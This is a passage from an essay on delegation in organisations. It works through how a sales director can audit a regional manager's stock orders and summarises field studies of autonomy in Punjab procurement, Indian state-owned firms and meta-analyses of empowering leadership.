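It makes sense for the director to look for sabotage last, because the other explanations are easier to check and a false accusation may create the grievance she suspected. One useful sign is that a frightened manager tends to follow every rule, including those that inconvenience him, while a saboteur chooses which to follow. The reasons can also overlap, as a manager who is angry about his bonus may also be afraid of the director. If she backs his judgement and nothing changes, she should look again at his reasons.

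A leader can write the purpose into the order, as in a statement of intent: "Match the nearest rival's price each Monday, so that regular customers have no reason to leave. If that means selling below cost, ring me first." She should also require anyone who expects an order to do harm to warn her before carrying it out, unless the delay would do more harm. A manager who carries out a bad order as sabotage then loses his best protection, because she can fairly punish him for keeping quiet about a loss he saw coming, though not for obeying her. The rule also protects a manager who is afraid to object, because speaking up becomes part of his job.

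The duty to warn her works only if she answers. If she ignores three warnings, managers will send the fourth only to have it on file, then match the sale price with a clear conscience. She could promise to reply within a day and let managers follow the order's stated purpose if she doesn't.

The Follow the Rules Act gives some protection to American federal employees who refuse an order to break a law, rule or regulation. Brookings' *When told to break the law must feds just follow orders* notes that the Act still applies even though the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss most heads of independent agencies at will. But the Act doesn't cover orders that are lawful but harmful, such as an order to match the prices in a closing-down sale, so an organisation needs its own rule for these.

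The director may worry that putting things right with the angry manager will teach the others that sabotage works. She can reduce that risk by hearing everyone's complaints about bonuses on fixed dates and deciding them on their merits. If she was wrong to charge him for the faulty drills, she should repay him. If she was right, she should still give him her reasons and a chance to dispute them, since unfair procedures seem to provoke malicious compliance. If he still follows her orders after that without warning her that they will lose money, she should take the pricing decision away from him.

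## Checking whether delegation improves decisions

A sales director who lets her regional managers order stock will judge them mostly by the orders that go wrong. She sees unsold heaters in the stockroom but hears nothing about the ones that sold. To judge the managers fairly, she needs a random sample of orders and needs to know what she would have ordered in each case.

### Forty orders

Suppose a regional manager places 400 orders a year for seasonal goods. With each order, he files the facts he relied on and his forecast of demand. An assistant picks one order in ten at random and shows the file to the director soon after the goods arrive. By then the goods can't be returned, but nobody knows yet how they will sell, so the director can't overrule the manager or judge his decision with hindsight.

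The director sees the file in stages. She first writes down what she would have ordered using only head office figures. She then reads the manager's facts, but not his forecast or his order, and writes down a second figure, her informed choice. She looks at his order last. If it differs from her second figure by more than a tenth, she notes why she thinks they disagree. Shattuck's test of American battalions compared leaders with subordinates in a similar way, but it had no real outcome to compare them with. The director does have one, because at the end of the season she learns how many customers wanted the goods, including those who asked after the shop had sold out. An order counts as right if it was within a tenth of that number.

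| His order and her informed choice | Orders | Who was right | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 20 | Both | Nothing |
| Agreed | 6 | Neither | Look for a mistake they share |
| Differed because he lacked a fact she had | 4 | She was | Send him such facts |
| Differed because he wanted something else | 3 | She was | Change his bonus or cap his orders |
| Differed because he misread the facts | 2 | She was | Train him |
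| Differed | 5 | He was | Find out what he saw |

His forecasts help her sort the mismatches. In four cases his forecast was too low because nobody had told him that head office was about to advertise the product. In three it was about right, but he ordered far more than he expected to sell, because his bonus depends on sales and he doesn't pay for leftovers. In two he had all the facts but drew the wrong conclusion, for example by treating an unusually cold winter as normal. In the last five he knew better than she did. He had noted that a caravan site was opening, and she didn't realise how many heaters its owner would want.

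The manager got 25 of the 40 orders right. The director's first figure, which she would have used if she had kept the decision and asked nobody, was right for 16. Her informed choice was right for 29, but making it for every order would mean reading 400 files a year, which would take five working weeks at half an hour each. Delegation therefore gives her nine of the 13 extra correct orders she would get by reading the files, and saves her the five weeks. If she also corrects nine of his mistakes, he will get 34 right, five more than she did after reading the files.

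Forty orders are enough to show a large difference but not a small one. Suppose the subordinate alone was right in 13 cases and the leader's first figure alone was right in four. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in twenty. The sample is much weaker evidence of who judges better when both have the facts. The subordinate was right in five of their 14 disagreements, or 36 per cent, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 16 to 61 per cent. A sample can also miss rare disasters. If one order in a hundred is ruinous, there is a 67 per cent chance that a sample of 40 contains none, so the leader should check all the largest orders separately.

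### Why agreement is a poor score

The manager's orders agreed with the director's informed choice in 26 cases out of 40, or 65 per cent. If she set him a target of 90 per cent agreement, she would be counting the six orders they both got wrong as successes and the five where he knew better as failures. The other nine disagreements were his mistakes. Once she has corrected those, they will agree on 35 orders and he will get 34 right. If she then presses him to agree on the remaining five, agreement will reach 100 per cent, but the number of right orders will fall to 29.

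Agreement can also be high even when the manager decides badly. If he and the director each approve nine in ten refund requests at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Once he knows that she scores him on agreement, he has the same reason as a yes-man to guess her view. He can also choose which facts to put in the file. If he mentions the caravan site but not the two that closed, she will choose the same large order he did. She should therefore check some of the facts independently, perhaps by ringing the site.

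The director can't always compare both choices with the outcome. If the manager refuses a builder credit, nobody finds out whether the builder would have paid. The earlier study of hiring managers partly got around this problem by following applicants whom a manager had passed over and the firm hired later. The director could toss a coin whenever she and the manager disagree about a small credit account, to decide whose answer to follow. After enough tosses, she could compare the results of following his answers with the results of following hers. She would need his consent, because she would be taking back about half of those decisions.

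### An experiment with government buyers

The director can't learn from a sample of one manager's orders what would happen if she gave all her managers more freedom. To find out, somebody has to give more freedom to some people and not to others. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, did this with about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan.

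Each officer buys supplies such as pens, paper and light bulbs for a government office. He collects quotes and places the order, but the supplier is not paid until a separate official, the accountant general, approves the paperwork. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the experiment, reports that offices paid from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

Bandiera and colleagues randomly divided 688 offices into four groups, and 587 took part. In the first group, each officer received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000, or a tenth of the average budget) to spend without prior approval. For the rest of the budget, the officer got a list of the only documents the accountant general could demand. Officers in the second group competed for bonuses of up to two months' salary, which a committee awarded based on value for money. The third group had both the autonomy and the bonuses, and the fourth had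 neither.

To compare purchases of similar goods, the researchers had officers enter a detailed description of each item in an online system. They collected data on about 21,000 purchases of 25 common goods over two years. They also visited offices at random to inspect the goods and found no false descriptions.

Giving officers autonomy cut the prices they paid by 8 to 9 per cent, and they did not buy poorer goods. Bonuses alone cut prices by about 3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. If that estimate is right, the government saved $1.45 for every dollar it paid out. Adding bonuses to autonomy did not improve on autonomy alone.

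Suppliers who wait months for their money charge more, so faster payment probably accounts for some of the saving. It can't account for all of it, because that would mean suppliers had been charging 242 per cent interest a year. The officers also reported spending 16 per cent more time on procurement when they had more autonomy. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this extra effort from a subordinate who no longer expects to be overruled.

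There was no sign in the prices that a few officers used their freedom to steal. Theft should have raised the highest prices even as the average fell, but if anything the highest prices fell too. The officers still had to account for the cash in an audit after the end of the year, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done without checks. The goods were also simple ones that anyone can price. An officer buying hospital scanners would have many more ways to waste money, and quality would be much harder to compare.

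### When the monitor is a subordinate too

The accountant general's staff had goals of their own, whereas in the simplest theory a leader who can't watch her subordinate appoints a monitor who shares hers. Offices lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of June, so an official who holds back approvals until then has a good deal of power over them. Bandiera and colleagues used the share of purchases approved in June to identify districts with obstructive monitors. They didn't try to distinguish corruption from laziness.

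Autonomy made no difference to prices where monitors left less than 22 per cent of approvals until June, but cut them by around 15 per cent where the share was higher. Bonuses, by contrast, cut prices by about 6 per cent under prompt monitors but had no effect where the share was above 48 per cent. An officer can do little to earn a bonus if every supplier expects to wait until summer to be paid.

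This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers had not planned it in advance and could not assign monitors to districts at random. Without random assignment, slow districts may differ in some other way that matters, although the researchers found that slowness was unrelated to a district's population, health, education or poverty.

Their model explains why a monitor can do more harm than good. Suppose the lowest price for a box of paper is 100 rupees. Officers and monitors are either reliable or wasteful, meaning corrupt or lazy. The table gives the price in each case, with figures chosen to fit the model's assumptions.

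| | No monitor | Reliable monitor | Wasteful monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable officer | 100 | 100 | 112 |
| Wasteful officer | 115 | 110 | 120 |

A reliable monitor saves five rupees by restraining a wasteful officer. A wasteful monitor raises the price whoever the officer is, because he adds his own delays or bribes. If half of the officers are wasteful, the average price is 107.5 rupees with no monitors, 105 with reliable ones and 116 with wasteful ones. Monitoring therefore pays only if fewer than about 23 per cent of monitors are wasteful. The monitors have to be clearly better than the people they check, which is hard to achieve if both come from the same organisation and face the same temptations.

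An honest monitor may also pursue the wrong goal. In Punjab, far more officers said that incomplete paperwork would severely damage their careers than said that overpaying would, although the government's stated aim was value for money. In the hardware chain, the finance manager who approves stock orders may get into trouble for a missing signature but never for heaters that arrive after the cold spell. The director can include him in her check by recording how long he held each of the 40 orders and what he changed. If he held them for nine days on average and changed two, she should find out whether those two changes saved more than the delays cost.

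### Managers who used their freedom to grow

In 1997 the Indian government began letting the boards of profitable state-owned companies make some large decisions without asking their ministries. A company could apply if it had made a profit for three years running and its assets exceeded its debts. Its board could then invest up to a set limit, introduce training and early-retirement schemes, and form joint ventures. In *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes*, Kala (2024) followed 165 of these companies from 1992 to 2009.

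Companies that apply for autonomy may have been about to do well anyway. Kala therefore compared the 89 companies that met the conditions before the scheme began with the 76 that did not, whether or not they later applied. Three quarters of the 89 eventually received autonomy.

Value added (sales minus the cost of materials and energy) rose by 5.4 billion rupees more at the qualifying companies than at the others, roughly doubling its earlier level. The increase came from expansion, with capital growing by an extra 11 billion rupees and the wage bill by an extra 0.76 billion. There was no measurable gain in productivity.

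The government wanted more than output from these companies, and some of its other aims suffered. Markups, the amount by which prices exceed costs, rose by about half their average level. The chance that a company was building any housing for its staff in a given year fell by 14.5 percentage points, against an average of only 15.2 per cent. But the companies borrowed less from the government, which was one purpose of the scheme, and they did not switch to temporary workers.

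This is probably the clearest field evidence that delegation can harm a leader's aims while improving the figures she is most likely to look at. The managers did what they had already wanted to do. Managers generally prefer to reinvest profits, but before 1997 some companies had paid the government a dividend in every profitable year. Kala takes this as a sign of a stronger conflict of interest. Value added rose almost twice as much at these companies as at the rest. Among companies that qualified for autonomy, those that had paid these regular dividends were at least 34 percentage points more likely to take it up.

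A steady dividend may partly be a sign of a healthy business, though the difference in take-up remained after Kala allowed for sales and profits. If her reading is right, the people keenest to be given a decision may be the least likely to make it as the leader wishes. The director shouldn't hand over stock orders just because a manager keeps asking for them. She should also decide what she wants from the orders before she scores them. A manager who sells every heater by dropping the spare parts that regular customers rely on would do well in a check that counted only heater sales.

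Kala's study is not an experiment, so profitable companies might have grown faster even without the scheme. This is less likely because the two groups had followed similar trends before 1997, and qualifying companies that never received autonomy showed no such growth.

### Decentralised firms in good times and bad

Kala cites two studies of private firms on when delegation helps. In one, Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2021 that decentralised firms outperformed centralised rivals in the industries that the financial crisis hit harder. This fits the theory, because local information is worth more when conditions change quickly and a head office's past figures become a poor guide.

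In the other study, from 2012, Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen identified trust as one influence on whether firms decentralise. That makes comparisons between firms harder to interpret. A firm whose people trust each other may both delegate more and cope better with a crisis, and it might have coped just as well if head office had made the decisions.

### Surveys of empowered staff

Psychologists have studied many more workplaces, but they measure something broader than delegation. In *Empowering leadership*, Lee, Willis and Tian (2018) define the term as delegating authority, encouraging people to make their own decisions, coaching them, sharing information and asking for their views. A leader could score well by coaching and listening while still making most decisions herself.

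Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, find that staff with empowering leaders perform better. *Employee Responses to Empowering Leadership* (Kim, Beehr and Prewett, 2018) combined 55 samples and found a correlation of 0.31 between empowering leadership and staff behaviour and performance. The correlation with what staff thought of the leader was much higher, at 0.59. Often the same employee describes the leader and rates their own work, so someone who likes their leader may give high marks to both.

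The largest of these analyses, *Empowering leadership and leadership effectiveness* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), combined 183 studies, 63 of them in Chinese. The average correlation between empowering leadership and individual performance was 0.36, but it depended heavily on how researchers had collected the data.

| Who supplied the ratings, and when | Correlation with individual performance |
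|---|---|
| One source, at one time | 0.46 |
| Several sources, at one time | 0.32 |
| One source, at different times | 0.26 |
| Several sources, at different times | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.46 would mean that empowering leadership accounts for 21 per cent of the variation in performance. The most careful method gives a correlation of 0.19, which is under 4 per cent of the variation. Kim and colleagues found that the source of the ratings explained little of the difference between studies. Both findings can be true because studies that use the same method can still differ widely. Zhang and colleagues included more studies and also took account of timing, so 0.19 seems the safer estimate.

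For teams, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32, which fell to 0.23 after they allowed for unpublished studies with weak results. For whole companies, the correlation was 0.21, but this was based on only nine samples, and the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.47.

Even 0.19 may not be the effect of empowerment. *When Empowering Employees Works and When It Doesn't*, Lee, Willis and Tian's 2018 summary of their meta-analysis, acknowledges that leaders give more responsibility to people who already do well. Most of the 105 studies they combined relied on leaders' ratings of their staff, and few used objective results such as sales. *A review of the effectiveness of empowering leadership*, by Cheong, Yammarino and colleagues, also raises the possibility of reverse causation and suggests that the benefits may not increase steadily with empowerment.

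Lee and colleagues found that empowering leadership was more strongly linked to creativity and helping colleagues than to performance on routine tasks. On routine tasks, empowering leaders did little better than other leaders and sometimes worse. In one study, the extra responsibility burdened employees and increased their stress. Some employees also see delegation as a sign that the leader is avoiding hard decisions. The link with routine performance was stronger among newer employees, and Lee and colleagues suggest this is because newcomers are keen to make a good impression. If so, the benefit may fade as they settle in, and the director can't infer from it whether a new manager knows enough to order stock.

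### Where delegation has raised performance

The best evidence of improvement comes from Punjab, where the conditions were unusually favourable. The officers knew their suppliers and could judge a fair price for paper without expert help. The people who lost authority had been causing delays. The cash covered only a tenth of the average budget, and auditors reviewed it afterwards. Where monitors were already prompt, the same freedom brought no improvement, so a leader should find out what harm an approval is doing before she expects to gain by removing it.

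The Indian companies had shown they could make a profit before they were given more freedom, and Kala warns that persistent loss-makers might not be able to use the same freedom well. The profitable companies' output grew because their managers wanted growth. To protect aims the managers didn't share, the government would have needed some other measure, such as requiring a certain amount of staff housing. The gain from delegating also depends on how good the alternative is, as the earlier studies of Gujarat's inspectors and of hiring managers showed.

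The director could run a trial by letting ten of her 20 shops, picked at random, order their own stock for a year. If a typical shop's profit moves 15 per cent up or down from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, the difference between the two groups would have to reach about 13 per cent before she could be reasonably sure it wasn't chance. If ordering their own stock raised profits by 9 per cent, she would have about one chance in four of detecting it. She would learn more for the same effort by reviewing individual orders, because she would be comparing the manager's figure with her own for the same goods in the same week. She should also decide beforehand what she will do if the trial is inconclusive. Leaders in the laboratory tended to keep decisions even when delegating would have benefited them, and she may be inclined to treat an unclear result as a reason to take the orders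 back.
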